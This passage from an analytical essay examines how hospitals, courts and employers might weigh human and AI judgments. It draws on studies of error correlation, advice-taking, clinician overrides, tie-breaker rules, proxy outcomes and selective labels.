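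For squared error, I think requiring paired records is too strict. A hospital can measure the doctor's errors on one set of patients, the model's errors on another, and their disagreement on a third set whose outcomes it doesn't know. If the three sets contain the same mix of patients, the hospital can calculate the error correlation that the fixed-weight formula needs. These measurements aren't enough for yes-or-no decisions, because all three are identical at North and South.

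The theorem does not cover rules that also use the type of case. Suppose separate records show that a radiologist is more accurate than the model on blurred scans and less accurate on clear ones. The hospital can then assign each type of scan to whichever is better at it and be more accurate overall than either alone, without records of both judging the same scans. Peng and colleagues leave open whether their result extends to decisions with more than two possible answers.

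### Assuming independence

Other research has produced combining rules with guarantees. According to Peng and colleagues, these rules succeed because either the partners err independently or someone has learned how they behave jointly.

The classic case of independence is Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem. If each juror is more likely to be right than wrong, and they err independently, a majority vote is more accurate than any single juror. Engineers can make a group of models somewhat more independent by training them on different random samples, but they can't do this with a doctor, who may well be reading the same chart as the model.

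The ten patients show how wrong an estimate can be when it falsely assumes independence. The doctor's 0.8 gives odds of 4, the model's 0.4 gives odds of 2/3, and the starting odds of infection are 1.5 because six of the ten patients are infected. If the doctor's and model's evidence were independent given the truth, the odds after a disagreement would be 4 × 2/3 ÷ 1.5 = 1.78, or a 64% chance of infection. The true share of these patients who are infected is 0% at North and 100% at South.

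Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, compared people's forecasting errors with those of OpenAI's GPT-5 models. The errors had a correlation of 0.96 on ForecastBench, which contains questions about future events and 7,383 human forecasts. The correlation was 0.22 for forecasts of 43 social science survey experiments.

The error correlation of 0.96 is weaker evidence against independence than it looks. Two forecasters who said 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors even if they shared no evidence, because each outcome would make both wrong in the same direction. The human forecasts on ForecastBench also had a mean squared error of 0.514, about twice the error from always saying 50%. The correlation of about 0.4 that Steyvers and colleagues estimated between people and image classifiers is better evidence, because their model separates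 the true label from the noise in each partner's scores.

Changing the model's instructions helped only a little. When Byun and Wilder asked for contrarian reasoning, the correlation fell to 0.50 on ForecastBench and to −0.34 on the survey experiments, the only time it was negative. On the survey experiments, combining the forecasts then lowered the squared error by about 6% compared with the best use of the human forecasts alone.

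A hospital needs paired records to test whether its doctor and model are independent given the truth. If it assumes independence to avoid collecting those records, it has to accept the assumption untested.

### Learning the joint behaviour

The alternative is to learn from past cases when to trust the human and when to trust the algorithm. Learned deferral does this, as do the regression and the Bayesian method that Yáñez and colleagues compared.

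Nalisnick and colleagues discuss a remedy from Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez, which is to calibrate the model separately at each level of the human's confidence. At North, among the patients the doctor puts at 0.8, the model's 0.8 would become 1 and its 0.4 would become 0. Among those she puts at 0.4, the model's 0.4 would become 0.5 and its 0.8 would become 0. The adjusted model then gets both disagreements right. But to do this, the hospital needs paired records at every level of the doctor's confidence.

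Byun and Wilder ask whether partial knowledge is enough to build a rule that never has a higher squared error than the person alone. The person knows how accurate her own forecasts are. She also knows how closely the model's forecasts track hers, since she can check this without outcomes. She doesn't know how closely the model's forecasts track the truth. Byun and Wilder's rule starts from her forecast and adds a small multiple of the part of the model's forecast that hers doesn't predict.

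This is guaranteed to help if the model's forecasts have at least some minimum covariance with the truth and the model's errors are not positively correlated with the person's. If the errors may be positively correlated, the condition is stricter. For normally distributed errors and a calibrated person, the stricter condition is that the model's forecasts covary more with the truth than with the person's forecasts. A model that just repeats her forecasts fails this condition because the two covariances are equal. If she knew the joint distribution of the truth and both sets of forecasts, she could use any new information in the model's forecasts to improve on her own.

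### A claimed limit on error correlation

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) argue in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* that above a certain error correlation, no rule based on the partners' answers and confidence can beat the better partner. If they were right, a hospital could estimate the correlation to find out whether combining was worth attempting.

In Guo and colleagues' model, each partner receives a hidden signal about the patient. The signals follow one normal distribution for infected patients and another, with the same spread, for uninfected ones. The partner's sensitivity, d, is the distance between the two means in standard deviations, and the partner's confidence depends on where the signal falls relative to their cut-off. Two equally accurate partners can gain from combining their decisions only if the correlation between their errors is below roughly their accuracy. If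 each is right 80% of the time, for example, that correlation must be below about 0.8.

The paper's mathematics doesn't support the claim that no combining rule is safe without paired records. For equally accurate partners, its general formula for the correlation threshold reduces to a²/(1 − a), where a is the accuracy of each partner. At 80% accuracy the threshold is 3.2, but a correlation can't exceed 1. The paper describes the formula as exact only for accuracies near 50%, yet it applies the threshold to partners at 75% and 80%.

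More seriously, their confidence model doesn't imply any such threshold. If the two signals are jointly normal with correlation r, combining them improves the separation between infected and uninfected patients by a factor of √(2 / (1 + r)), which follows from the work of Steyvers and colleagues. This factor is above 1 for every r below 1, so high correlation makes the gain small but doesn't eliminate it. With r = 0.9, for example, two partners who are each right 80% of the time can still reach about 80.6% together.

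The paper's formula for team accuracy also gives an impossible result. For two partners who are each 80% accurate and make uncorrelated errors, it gives 97.7%. Both partners are wrong in 4% of cases, and the recommended rule always picks one of their two answers, so it can't be right more than 96% of the time. The best possible accuracy with independent signals is about 88%. Another theorem limits the gain to a multiple of the square root of the difference in sensitivity, which would mean that two equally sensitive partners gain nothing. The paper's proofs are partly sketches, and the full derivations are left to an extended version.

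Guo and colleagues also test their theory on the noisy photographs from ImageNet-16H and on CIFAR-10H. On ImageNet-16H, the 2,153 human–AI pairs below the threshold gained 4.2 percentage points on average, while the 1,847 pairs at or above it gained 0.3, which was not statistically significant. Predicted and observed team accuracy correlated at 0.94 on ImageNet-16H and 0.91 on CIFAR-10H.

These correlations are less impressive than they sound, since a team's accuracy naturally rises and falls with that of its members. It is also puzzling that the paper reports 4,000 pairs, because 145 participants and 20 models can form only 2,900. The results fit the familiar finding that partners gain less when their errors are more correlated. I wouldn't use the threshold to decide whether to combine a doctor's decisions with a model's.

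### How many paired records are enough

Peng and colleagues argue that guarantees require paired records but don't say how many. An ordinary confidence interval gives a rough idea. Suppose the doctor was right in a share q of n past disagreements. The 95% interval for the true share is approximately

q ± 1.96·√(q(1 − q) / n)

If she was right in 60 of 100 disagreements, the interval runs from 50.4% to 69.6%, so the hospital has reasonable evidence that she is right more often than the model when they disagree. The table shows how many disagreements the hospital needs for the interval to exclude 50%, and how many paired records it needs to get that many disagreements.

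| Share of disagreements in which the doctor is right | Disagreements needed | Records if they disagree on 20% of cases | Records if they disagree on 10% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 381 | 1,905 | 3,810 |
| 60% | 93 | 465 | 930 |
| 70% | 21 | 105 | 210 |

These are minimum figures. If the true share is 60%, the share in a sample of 93 disagreements will fall below that about half the time, and the hospital needs roughly twice as many disagreements to have an 80% chance of detecting the doctor's advantage.

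The overall share of disagreements in which the doctor is right is also not enough to choose a good rule. At both North and South, the doctor is right in one of the two disagreements, so the share is 50%, yet the best rule at one is the worst at the other. A hospital can calculate this overall share without paired records, from the accuracy of the doctor and the model and how often they disagree. It needs paired records to find the share for each kind of disagreement. At North, the doctor is always wrong when she says yes and the model's output is no, and always right in the reverse case.

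This multiplies the number of records needed. If the doctor also reports low, medium or high confidence, there are six kinds of disagreement. If the share is 60% in each, the six kinds are equally common, and the doctor and the algorithm disagree on 20% of cases, the hospital needs about 2,800 records. A very strong pattern takes far fewer records to detect. If the doctor has been right in every disagreement of one kind, six such cases are enough to exclude 50%. That calculation uses an exact interval because the formula above breaks down when q is 0 or 1.

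A hospital may be able to assemble many of these records without waiting for new patients. If it has kept the doctor's judgments, the outcomes and the data the model needs, it can run the model on old cases that the developers didn't use to train it.

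## Whether people apply the weight that a model assigns

A hospital can calculate that its pathologist's estimate should get a weight of 0.345. But if she sees the model's estimate and then signs the report herself, she decides how much each one counts. In most workplaces a person combines the estimates, so the computed weight is only advice. If people weigh the estimates badly, an employer can change the advice or stop letting them do the weighing.

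### Teams and their better partner

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, note that these losses were concentrated in decision tasks. They also cite a 2021 review of 53 articles, in which people with an algorithm's help outperformed both people alone and the algorithm alone in only 16.

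In the meta-analysis, combinations of people and AI tended to gain where people were the more accurate partner and to lose where the AI was. Most of the experiments predate today's large language models, and many used simple classifiers. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) add in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that almost 98% of the variation between the results reflects real differences between studies, not chance. The average is therefore a poor forecast for any particular hospital.

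The reversal could arise even if people treated advice the same way in both situations. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) estimated how people respond when an AI contradicts them, using ten data sets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. On average, people switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong.

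Suppose a doctor is right 75% of the time, an AI is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Both are right in 60% of cases. Only the doctor is right in 15%, and she keeps her answer in 80% of those, which adds 12 points. Only the AI is right in 20%, and she switches to its answer in 34% of those, which adds 6.8 points. The team is therefore right 78.8% of the time, which is better than the doctor but worse than the AI.

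If we swap the two accuracies, the same switching rates make the team right 81.1% of the time, slightly better than the doctor's 80%. In both situations the doctor mostly keeps her own answer, so the team ends up a little more accurate than she is. The team therefore beats both partners only if she was already the better one, or very close to it.

### Weights measured in 2026

Liu and Sinchaisri measured weights directly in an online game. Sixty-nine people acted as city managers and forecast quantities such as the number of applications to a grant programme. They made a first forecast, saw a recommendation and made a final forecast. The researchers had fixed the recommendations in advance and labelled them as coming from an official AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert.

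A single weight fitted to all participants was 0.65 for the official AI and 0.55 for both the personal AI and the human expert. Averaging each participant's own weight-of-advice ratios gave 0.38 for the official AI, 0.41 for the personal AI and 0.44 for the human expert. The fitted weight counts rounds more heavily when the advice is far from the first forecast, while the average treats rounds more equally. The official AI therefore had the most influence by the fitted weight and the least by the average, although both were calculated from the same people's forecasts. The fitted weights also have wide confidence intervals, such as 0.42 to 0.79 for the official AI.

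When participants saw recommendations from both AIs, the fitted weights were 0.37 for the official system, 0.28 for the personal one and 0.35 for their own first forecast. In other rounds, they had to type a code within ten seconds or less to see the personal AI's advice. They obtained it in about half of the rounds with a four-character code and about a quarter of those with a ten-character code. Twenty of the 69 participants never obtained it in any of these rounds, so it could not influence their forecasts there, whatever weight a formula assigned to it.

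In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) asked 377 people to judge from photographs whether someone was over 21. Each participant saw 160 photographs. For each one, they gave the probability that the person was over 21, saw an AI's recommendation of "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could then revise the probability. If a probability above 50% counts as an answer of "over 21", people were right 62% of the time before the advice and 66% after it. The AI was right 76% of the time, so people would have done much better by copying it.

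The researchers told about half of the participants how accurate the AI was and that it did better than most people. This made no detectable difference to the accuracy of their final answers. So even when an employer knows how much weight people should give the model, telling them how accurate it is may not be enough to make them apply that weight.

How far people moved also depended on their first answer. The table compares their average moves with the moves that would result from multiplying the odds, as the log-odds rule does. The AI recommended "over 21" for 83% of the people who were over 21 and 30% of those who were under. That recommendation should multiply the odds of "over 21" by 0.83/0.30, or about 2.8. An "under 21" recommendation should likewise divide them by about 4.1.

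| First probability of "over 21" | AI's recommendation | Average move | Move from multiplying odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or less (average 2.5%) | Over 21 | +29 points | +4 points |
| 40% to 50% | Over 21 | +8 points | about +24 points |
| 50% to 60% | Under 21 | −8 points | about −32 points |
| 90% or more (average 97.6%) | Under 21 | −20 points | −7 points |

By this standard, people moved too little when they were undecided and too far when they were almost sure. The second finding is less certain because the calculation assumes that their first probabilities were calibrated and that the AI's evidence was independent of theirs. People who are right only 62% of the time and often report near-certainty are probably overconfident, so a large move may be a sensible correction. The small moves by undecided people are harder to defend, because someone at 45% has little evidence of their own,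 and an AI with 76% accuracy should have the most influence then.

### Naive advice weighting

Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong describe a habit they call naive advice weighting, in which people give advice nearly the same weight in every case, even when they know something relevant that the algorithm doesn't. McLaughlin and Spiess also credit them with finding that people often wrongly assume relationships are linear, and with developing strategies to help teams overcome this.

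Suppose a model forecasts sales of 300 units every week, and a manager always gives equal weight to its forecast and her own. In an ordinary week she has no extra information and guesses 340. The average is 320, but sales are 300. The next week she knows that a festival will raise demand and forecasts 360. The average is 330, but sales are 350. She is 20 units off both times, because she gave her own forecast too much weight in the ordinary week and too little in the festival week.

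The manager would do better to adjust the model's forecast than to average it with her own. If she expects the festival to add 50 units, she should add 50 to the model's 300 that week and leave its forecasts for other weeks unchanged. To avoid counting the festival twice, she has to know whether the model's calendar already includes it. Telling people what information the model uses could therefore help them more than telling them how accurate it is.

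For yes-or-no decisions, the equivalent habit is to accept the same share of the AI's contradictions whether they are right or wrong. If a doctor accepts a share a of them, the team's accuracy is

(1 − a) × (doctor's accuracy) + a × (AI's accuracy)

If the doctor accepts right and wrong advice equally often, the combined result lies between the doctor's own and the algorithm's, even if their errors are correlated. The same is true of a constant weight in Donahue and colleagues' model. For the combined result to beat both, the doctor has to accept right advice more often than wrong advice, by a large enough margin.

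People in these studies did slightly better than they would have by applying a constant weight. Berger and colleagues' figures of 34% and 20% show that people can partly tell right advice from wrong, and Kovach and colleagues' participants clearly varied how far they moved. But how far they moved depended on how strongly they disagreed with the AI, which is a poor guide to whether it has made a mistake.

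### What a team needs to beat both partners

Campagner and colleagues work out how much discernment a person needs for the human-AI team to beat the AI alone or the person alone. They assume that when the person and the AI agree, their shared answer is the final decision. The team's decision then differs from the AI's only when the person overrides it, so the team beats the AI only if correct overrides outnumber mistaken ones. They call this condition human correction, and it goes back to Meehl's broken-leg example. Similarly, the team beats the person only if the AI is right in most of the cases where the person switches to its answer, a condition they call algorithmic correction.

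If the AI is more accurate than the person, a team that beats the AI also beats the person, so human correction of the AI is enough for the team to outperform both. A hospital whose model is more accurate than its doctors therefore needs to track only the share of overrides that turn out to be right.

The knee MRI study shows what happens when this share is too low. Of 1,548 readings, the radiologist and a simulated AI were both right at first in 958 and both wrong in 83. They disagreed in the remaining 507.

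| Who was right at first | Radiologist kept own answer | Radiologist took the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Only the AI (284 readings) | 238, all wrong | 46, all right |
| Only the radiologist (223 readings) | 202, all right | 21, all wrong |

The radiologists were right 76% of the time alone and 77% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 80% of the time. The radiologists overrode the AI 440 times and were right in 202 of those cases, or 46%. Either the radiologist or the AI was right in about 95% of readings, so always following whichever was right would have given about 95% accuracy. That figure depends on hindsight, as oracle weights do, so it is not a realistic target for a hospital.

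A much smaller change would have been enough for the team to beat the AI. The team had 1,196 right answers and the AI alone had 1,242. The radiologists wrongly overrode the AI in 238 readings. If they had accepted its answer in 47 of those and changed nothing else, the team would have beaten both the AI alone and the radiologists alone.

The team fell short by 46 answers, and the overrides account for 36 of them. The other ten come from readings where the radiologist and the AI had agreed. In those readings, the radiologists changed a shared right answer to a wrong one 11 times and a shared wrong answer to a right one once. Campagner and colleagues' general condition takes such changes into account by requiring the net gain from overrides and the net gain from switches to each exceed the net loss from changing shared answers.

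The next table gives the results of all seven clinical studies.

| Study | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Clinicians with AI | Kept own answer (right / wrong) | Took AI's answer (right / wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 / 238 | 46 / 21 |
| Heart tracings | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 / 102 | 71 / 12 |
| Bleeding risk, endoscopy | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 / 649 | 376 / 75 |
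| Bowel inflammation, capsule endoscopy | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 / 350 | 184 / 61 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 / 9 | 38 / 5 |
| Ulcerative colitis, endoscopy | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 / 345 | 174 / 141 |
| Colorectal lesions, endoscopy | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 / 251 | 827 / 540 |

In the first four rows, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and the team never beat it. In the last three, the clinicians were at least slightly more accurate than the AI, and the team beat both. This matches the reversal in the meta-analysis. The last row is less clear because Berger and colleagues put the AI's accuracy in the same colonoscopy study at 79%, not 73%. With that figure, the AI would be more accurate than the clinicians, though the team, at 80%, would still be more accurate than either.

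Campagner and colleagues' counts don't support their explanation of the four failures, a "dominance trap" in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. The clinicians often rejected the AI's advice, but in the wrong cases. The knee radiologists kept their own answer in 87% of disagreements, and clinicians in the other three failures did so in roughly 70%. Wrong rejections of the AI outnumbered wrong acceptances by 238 to 21 in the knee study and 649 to 75 in the bleeding study.

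There are also reasons to be cautious about the successes. In the colitis study, the team had 70 more right answers than the clinicians alone, but 37 of those came from cases where the clinician and the AI had first agreed. A second look at the video might have produced the same corrections without any AI. The spinal X-ray study has the largest gain, but it used only 12 images. The paper describes seven orthopedists, who would make 84 readings if each read every image once, but it reports 288. The knee study has a smaller mismatch, since 12 radiologists reading 120 scans once each would make 1,440 readings, but the reported number is 1,548. The paper doesn't explain either difference.

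### Designing advice around non-compliance

One response is to choose the advice knowing that people will follow only some of it. *The best decisions are not the best advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2026) takes this approach. McLaughlin and Spiess develop a version for yes-or-no decisions, in which an algorithm can recommend yes, recommend no or make no recommendation.

They assume that a recommendation can only move a person towards the recommended action. It then changes the decision only if the person would otherwise have chosen the opposite and is willing to comply. The designer should therefore ignore cases where a recommendation wouldn't change the decision, and choose the recommendation that works best in the rest.

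Suppose 100 job applicants look identical to an algorithm, and 60 of them would be good employees. If the algorithm decided alone, it should hire them all and would be right 60 times. But a manager makes the decisions after interviewing the applicants. She becomes sure about 50, of whom 40 are good and 10 are bad, and decides those correctly whatever the algorithm recommends. She is unsure about the other 50, of whom 20 are good and 30 are bad, and follows the algorithm's recommendation for them.

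| Recommendation for all 100 | Right if the algorithm decides | Right if the manager follows it only when unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Hire | 60 | 70 |
| Don't hire | 40 | 80 |

The algorithm that would make worse decisions on its own gives better advice here, because the manager follows it only for the weaker group. But if she came to trust the algorithm and followed it for everyone, she would be right only 40 times. A company that designs advice for people who follow it selectively has to keep checking that they still do.

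McLaughlin and Spiess tested the approach in an online experiment with 25 hypothetical hiring decisions per person. They randomly assigned people to recommendation algorithms that each made a different assumption about compliance. People did best with the algorithm that assumed they would follow it only when unsure, outperforming both people without help and the best algorithm alone. This is promising evidence that better advice can produce complementarity without changing who decides, though hypothetical hiring is very different from hospital care.

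The designer needs data on the mistakes people make without help, and must know or assume when people will follow a recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest training the algorithm on people's mistakes as well as outcomes, or randomising recommendations to measure the effect of each one.

When the advice is a numerical estimate, the designer can exaggerate it. The doctor who gives advice a weight of 0.3 moves only from 60% to 54% when she sees the model's 40%. If the hospital wants equal weights, it needs her to reach 50%, so it would have to show her about 27%, since 0.7·60 + 0.3·27 is roughly 50. Liu and Sinchaisri derive a general formula of this kind, which also allows for a second AI that the person may or may not consult.

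The hospital would be showing its doctor a number it doesn't believe. If she found out, she could reasonably trust the model less, and the hospital would then have to exaggerate more. At a weight of 0.1, it would have to show her −40%, which is impossible. It would also have to know her first estimate before showing her anything.

Liu and Sinchaisri's experiment included a simpler version, in which the official AI's recommendation offset the personal AI's error. If the personal AI was 30 units too high, the official one was 30 units too low. Someone who averaged the two and ignored their own forecast would have been exactly right. Participants' average error was 24.9 units with this advice and 30.3 with ordinary advice. The 95% interval for the difference ran from 15.4 units lower to 4.5 units higher, so the test was inconclusive. The experimenters set the recommendations using the true outcomes,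 which a real adviser wouldn't have.

### Letting a second person break ties

Berger and colleagues propose a method, the hybrid confirmation tree, in which people don't have to weigh advice. A person and an AI judge each case without seeing each other's answers. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person judges the case independently and breaks the tie.

If each person is right with probability p, the AI is right with probability q, and all errors are independent, the accuracy of this rule is

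p·q + p·(1 − q)·p + (1 − p)·q·p

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The second covers cases where only the first person is right and the tie-breaker agrees with them, and the third covers cases where only the AI is right and the tie-breaker agrees with it. With p = 0.75 and q = 0.8, the terms are 0.60, 0.1125 and 0.15, so the rule is right about 86% of the time. That is more often than the person or the AI alone, and more than the 78.8% calculated earlier for a doctor who receives the AI's advice directly.

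The result is the same as a majority vote among the two people and the AI. By Nitzan and Paroush's log-odds weights, it improves on the AI if the two people together outweigh it, which in odds means

q / (1 − q) < (p / (1 − p))²

People who are right 75% of the time have odds of 3 to 1 of being right. Squaring those odds gives 9 to 1, or 90%, so the rule beats any AI that is less than 90% accurate. For people who are right 60% of the time, the limit is only about 69%, and pairing them with an AI that is 80% accurate would lower the accuracy to about 74%.

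Errors in real data are not independent, and the no-free-lunch theorem covers majority votes. Berger and colleagues therefore tested the tie-breaker rule on recorded decisions from the ten data sets, which contain more than 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people. For each case, they applied the rule to every possible pair of people who had judged it without AI help, and compared the results with those of people who had received the AI's advice. The rule was more accurate than the advised people in all ten data sets, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points, with a pooled gain of about 4.5 points.

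The gain comes from how the two methods resolve disagreements. The figures below are averages over all ten data sets.

| When the first person and the AI disagree | Person who sees the advice | Independent tie-breaker |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right: chooses the AI's answer | 34% | 71% |
| AI is wrong: rejects the AI's answer | 80% | 47% |

The tie-breaker is right less often when the AI is wrong. If errors were independent, it would be right equally often in both rows. The 47% suggests that when the AI and one person get a case wrong, other people tend to get it wrong too. The rule still performs better because when the AI disagreed, it was right (about 21% of all cases) more often than it was wrong (about 13%).

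On these averages, the tie-breaker settles about 21 disagreements correctly out of every 100 cases (0.71 × 21 + 0.47 × 13). Always siding with the AI would also settle 21 correctly. So on average the tie-breaker seems to do about as well as the AI alone, and in some of the data sets it did worse. These results are good evidence that independent judgments beat direct advice, but much weaker evidence of complementarity. An employer who legally has to keep a person in charge could still prefer the tie-breaker.

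The rule generally kept its advantage when the AI's advice came with explanations or other extra information. Berger and colleagues compared it with 16 such versions of advice, and it was more accurate in 11. Its three losses came from a study of fake hotel reviews, where people alone were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%. A tie-breaker who is close to guessing adds little except noise, and people in that study would have been more accurate if they had copied the AI.

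The extra accuracy requires more labour. Across the ten data sets, the rule used one person for every case and a second in 20% to 49% of cases. On average, it needed about 34 extra judgments per 100 cases to get 4.5 more answers right, or between seven and eight extra judgments for each additional right answer. That much extra work could be justified for a cancer diagnosis but excessive for sorting beer reviews.

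The rule's benefit also depends on the tie-breaker's accuracy. Berger and colleagues sorted people into thirds by their unaided accuracy. When the tie-breaker came from the top third, the rule beat direct advice by 17 points for the weakest first judges and 5.6 points for the strongest. When the tie-breaker came from the bottom third, the rule did slightly worse than direct advice for everyone. A hospital could let junior doctors read every case and send only the disagreements to a senior doctor.

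### A trial that would settle the dispute

No experiment described here compares all of these methods on the same cases. A hospital could compare them by having every doctor record an unaided judgment and then randomly assigning the case to one of three groups. In the first, the doctor decides after seeing the model's ordinary output. In the second, the doctor decides after seeing a recommendation designed around expected compliance. In the third, nobody sees the model's output, and a second doctor breaks any tie.

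The hospital could also compute a weight from older cases beforehand, apply it to the unaided judgments in the first group, and compare the result with the doctors' final decisions. The formula and the doctors would start from the same judgments and the same model output, so any difference would come from how they combined the two. If the formula was more accurate, the doctors' own weighting would be making their decisions less accurate than they could be. If the doctors did better, they would be adding something the formula lacks, such as knowledge of a broken leg.

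The third group uses more labour, so a fair trial would give the other groups the same number of doctor-hours, perhaps by adding second opinions on the hardest cases. It would also report the accuracy of the model alone. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 80% to 84.5%, the trial would need about 1,150 cases in each group, and more in practice because decisions by the same doctor tend to be similar.

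## Whether past records measure the right errors

A reliance weight computed from past records is the best weight only for a particular way of scoring errors, measure of the outcome and period. If a hospital gets any of these wrong, it can calculate the weight correctly and still favor the clinician when it should favor the algorithm, or the reverse.

### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

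Suppose a doctor and a model screen the same 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have a disease. The doctor misses 10 cases and raises 90 false alarms. The model misses 30 cases and raises 40 false alarms.

| Rule | Misses | False alarms | Total errors | Cost if a miss counts as ten false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the doctor | 10 | 90 | 100 | 190 |
| Follow the model | 30 | 40 | 70 | 340 |
| Treat anyone whom either flags | 3 | 126 | 129 | 156 |

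A hospital that counts all errors equally would give the model all the weight. If a miss does as much harm as ten false alarms, the hospital should prefer the doctor. The doctor and the model do equal harm when a miss is 2.5 times as harmful as a false alarm. The last row assumes that the doctor's and the model's errors are independent among sick patients and among healthy ones. The rule in that row makes the most errors but does the least total harm.

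Part of the model's total of 340 comes from its cut-off, which engineers can lower so that the model flags more patients. If its scores for sick and healthy patients follow bell curves of equal width, the best cut-off gives about 12 misses and 129 false alarms, for a total of 252. The doctor still does better, but the hospital should adjust the cut-off before comparing the two.

The hospital doesn't have to decide exactly how much worse one type of error is than the other. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) proposes testing a range of ratios between the two harms and reporting which ones favour each way of deciding. This is useful when people disagree because the errors harm them differently. In lending, a default mostly hurts the lender, while a wrongly refused loan mostly hurts the applicant (D'Amour, 2025, *Advancing evaluation of AI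 systems when humans make the decisions*). The best weight for the lender may therefore be bad for applicants.

### Proxy outcomes

Hospitals often can't measure what they care about, so they use a proxy that is easier to record. The hospital tool mentioned earlier used patients' costs as a proxy for their needs. Health systems used it to choose patients for a programme of extra care, automatically enrolling those with the top 3% of scores.

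The tool looked fair when judged by cost. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues found in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019) that Black patients with the median score went on to cost $5,147 a year, while white patients with that score cost $4,995. But at the score for automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year, partly because they had less access to care. An accurate prediction of cost therefore understated their needs.

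The researchers then trained new algorithms on different outcomes. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk patients when the algorithm predicted cost, and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions.

Doctors also had a say in enrolment, but they corrected little of this. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random within each level of risk score would have given 18.3%, a difference that could easily be chance. Picking those with the most predicted chronic conditions at each level would have given 26.9%.

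A proxy can also distort a reliance weight. Suppose a doctor estimates patients' needs on a numerical scale with an error spread of 10. A model predicts cost on the same scale with an error spread of 8, and the difference between cost and need has a spread of 6. The three errors are independent and average zero.

| Outcome used for scoring | Doctor's mean squared error | Model's mean squared error | Doctor's best weight |
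|---|---|---|---|
| Need | 100 | 64 + 36 = 100 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 100 + 36 = 136 | 64 | 0.32 |

Measuring errors against cost instead of need lowers the doctor's weight from 0.50 to 0.32. With that weight, the combination appears to have a mean squared error of 43.5, but its mean squared error in estimating need is 56.5. Equal weights would give 50.

A proxy generally favours the partner that shares its errors. If the hospital used the doctor's final diagnosis as the true outcome, the bias would favour her instead, because her mistakes would count as correct.

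The remedy is a better outcome measure, at least for a sample of patients. Obermeyer and colleagues used chronic conditions and laboratory results such as blood sugar. This assumes that the new measure tracks need equally well in every group, which is also doubtful because people who rarely see a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

A court learns how a defendant behaves on release only if the judge releases them, so the cases with recorded outcomes aren't a random sample. *The Selective Labels Problem* named this difficulty. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) had to deal with it in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* when they compared judges' bail decisions with an algorithm's predictions. They also had a proxy problem, since judges may care about more than the outcome the algorithm predicts.

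To see how missing outcomes affect a weight, suppose a judge and an algorithm disagree about 200 defendants. The judge releases 100 whom the algorithm would jail, and 40 of them commit a new offence, so the judge is right about 60. The judge jails the other 100, whom the algorithm would release, and nobody finds out how many of them would have committed a new offence if released.

An analyst might fill the gap by assuming that the jailed defendants would have offended at the same rate as released defendants with similar files, which is 20%. The judge would then be right in 20 of the 100 jailed cases and 80 of the 200 cases overall, so the court should follow the algorithm. But the judge may have jailed these people because of something in the courtroom that the files don't mention, and perhaps 60 of them would have offended. The judge would then be right in 120 of the 200 cases, and the court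 should follow the judge.

Filling in jailed defendants' outcomes from similar files gives the judge too little weight when the judge has useful private information. If the judge reacts to something misleading, such as a defendant's clothes, the jailed defendants may be safer than predicted from their files, and in that case the method gives the judge too much weight.

Researchers have several ways to correct for missing outcomes:

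- **Comparing strict and lenient judges.** Kleinberg and colleagues used the fact that some judges release more defendants than others. Lenient judges release people whom strict judges would have jailed, so their records contain some of the missing outcomes. This works if courts assign cases more or less at random and lenient judges are about as good at spotting risk as strict ones.
- **Counting rare decisions more heavily.** Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues, in *Human-AI Collaboration with Bandit Feedback*, train a system to route cases to a person or an algorithm using outcomes seen only for the action taken. If doctors gave a drug to one in four patients of some kind, each treated patient counts four times. The method assumes that the records contain everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome. That rules out the broken leg, which is one of the best reasons to keep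 the human.
- **Using experts' agreement.** De Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail even when nothing is missing from the files. If judges never release a certain kind of defendant, for example, there is no outcome to count more heavily. They propose adding data based on cases where experts decide consistently. If the experts are consistently wrong, this treats their mistakes as the truth and gives the human too much weight.

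*Optimal regimes for algorithm-assisted human decision-making* uses the human's private information by treating the person's intended decision as an additional input. With the right data, this rule is at least as good as the best rule based on the files alone, and the gain can be considerable when the files omit something important. The hospital has to record the doctor's intended decision before anything else influences her.

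### What a randomised trial can recover

Ben-Michael and colleagues instead randomise whether the judge sees the algorithm's recommendation. In their trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, judges decided whether to require cash bail or release a defendant without a deposit. In a random subset of cases, the judges saw a recommendation based on the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which scores risk from age and criminal history.

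Because cases are assigned at random, both groups contain about the same share of people who would behave well if released without a deposit. If judges who see the recommendation release two more such people per 100 cases, they must also require unnecessary bail from two fewer. The researchers can therefore measure the change in false alarms without observing any individual false alarm.

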